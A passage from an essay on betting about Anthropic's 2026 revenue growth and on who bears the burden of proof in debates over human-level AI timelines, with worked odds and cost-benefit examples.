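The sceptic will probably win the bet on the end of the year, because growth at October's pace would bring the run rate to only about $105 billion by then. The June bet is much closer, because the same pace would bring the run rate to about $204 billion by June. If Anthropic instead added $10 billion every month, as it did in October, the run rate would reach $151 billion by June. finanzen.at reports that Anthropic expects its growth rate to decline, so the sceptic still has the better chance.

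The sceptic is also likely to win the bet on quarterly revenue. Anthropic's revenue was $4.73 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $11.6 billion in the second, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026), and $17 billion in the third, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). The third-quarter rise of about 46% is extraordinary but less than the 60% needed.

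Winning the bet wouldn't show that the sceptic was right about AI, because revenue can grow much faster than a doubter expected and still fall short of a trend of nearly 600% a year. To support the bet, the sceptic cited a leaked company projection of $150 billion in revenue in 2029, and Anthropic's run rate passed half of that three years early. Losing wouldn't have committed the sceptic to a different view either, since the sceptic had already said that high revenue needn't lead to human-level AI. A more useful bet would have tested something the advocates actually expected, such as one advocate's prediction that Anthropic would still be more than doubling its revenue every year once it was as large as the biggest technology companies.

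Another commenter tentatively questioned the sceptic's good faith, citing only that the sceptic had defended the same position for a while. The sceptic's offer of a public bet, even for $20, is slight evidence of sincerity. The commenter would have done better to point out the mistake about sandwiches.

### Who has the burden of proof?

The forum post put the burden of proof on people who expect AI's revenue growth to slow dramatically, while the sceptic put it on people who expect the trend to continue. Carrico had similarly demanded that advocates support their "extraordinary claims".

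How much evidence someone needs to change their mind depends on where they start. If the computer scientist is right to start with a 2% chance of human-level AI within 20 years, the odds against it are 49 to 1. To bring her to 50%, an advocate needs evidence that is 49 times as likely if human-level AI is coming in that time as if it isn't. People who make unusual predictions therefore have more to prove, but the two sides may disagree about which prediction is unusual. AI doing nearly all intellectual work would be unusual compared with the last two centuries of economic growth, while a sudden stop in progress would be unusual compared with the last few years of AI research. So she has to defend her 2% too, rather than treat it as the default.

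People often have to make decisions before the argument is settled. In his part of the reply to titotal, Lifland gives the example of deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot at first and pays off over a career. A student who ignores AI because it is too speculative is in practice assuming that it is far away. titotal recommends plans that would work under extreme uncertainty, and the AI Futures Project agrees, but Lifland points out that extreme uncertainty could mean many things. Someone who thinks human-level AI is equally likely to arrive in each of the next 1,000 years gives it a 2% chance within 20 years. Someone who gives a little weight to what AI companies' researchers expect will give a higher probability.

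How much evidence a decision requires depends on what is at stake. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent $20 million of harm if human-level AI arrived within 20 years, but would otherwise do nothing. It is worth buying if the chance of that arrival is above 5%, so the computer scientist, who puts it at 2%, should refuse. An advocate could raise her estimate to 5% with evidence about 2.6 times as probable if AI will arrive in that time as if it won't. Convincing her that the arrival is as likely as not would take evidence 49 times as probable. With an estimate just above 5%, she could consistently say that nobody has shown that AI is near and that the precaution is worth buying.

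This doesn't put the whole burden of proof on people who would ignore a serious risk. If it did, anyone could demand money by describing a large enough disaster. An advocate who proposes a precaution still has to show that the danger is likely enough to matter, that the precaution would work and that it wouldn't do more harm than it prevents. If the same precaution cost $15 million, it would be worth buying only if the chance of AI were above 75%, so a member of the group who put that chance at 60% should refuse it too.
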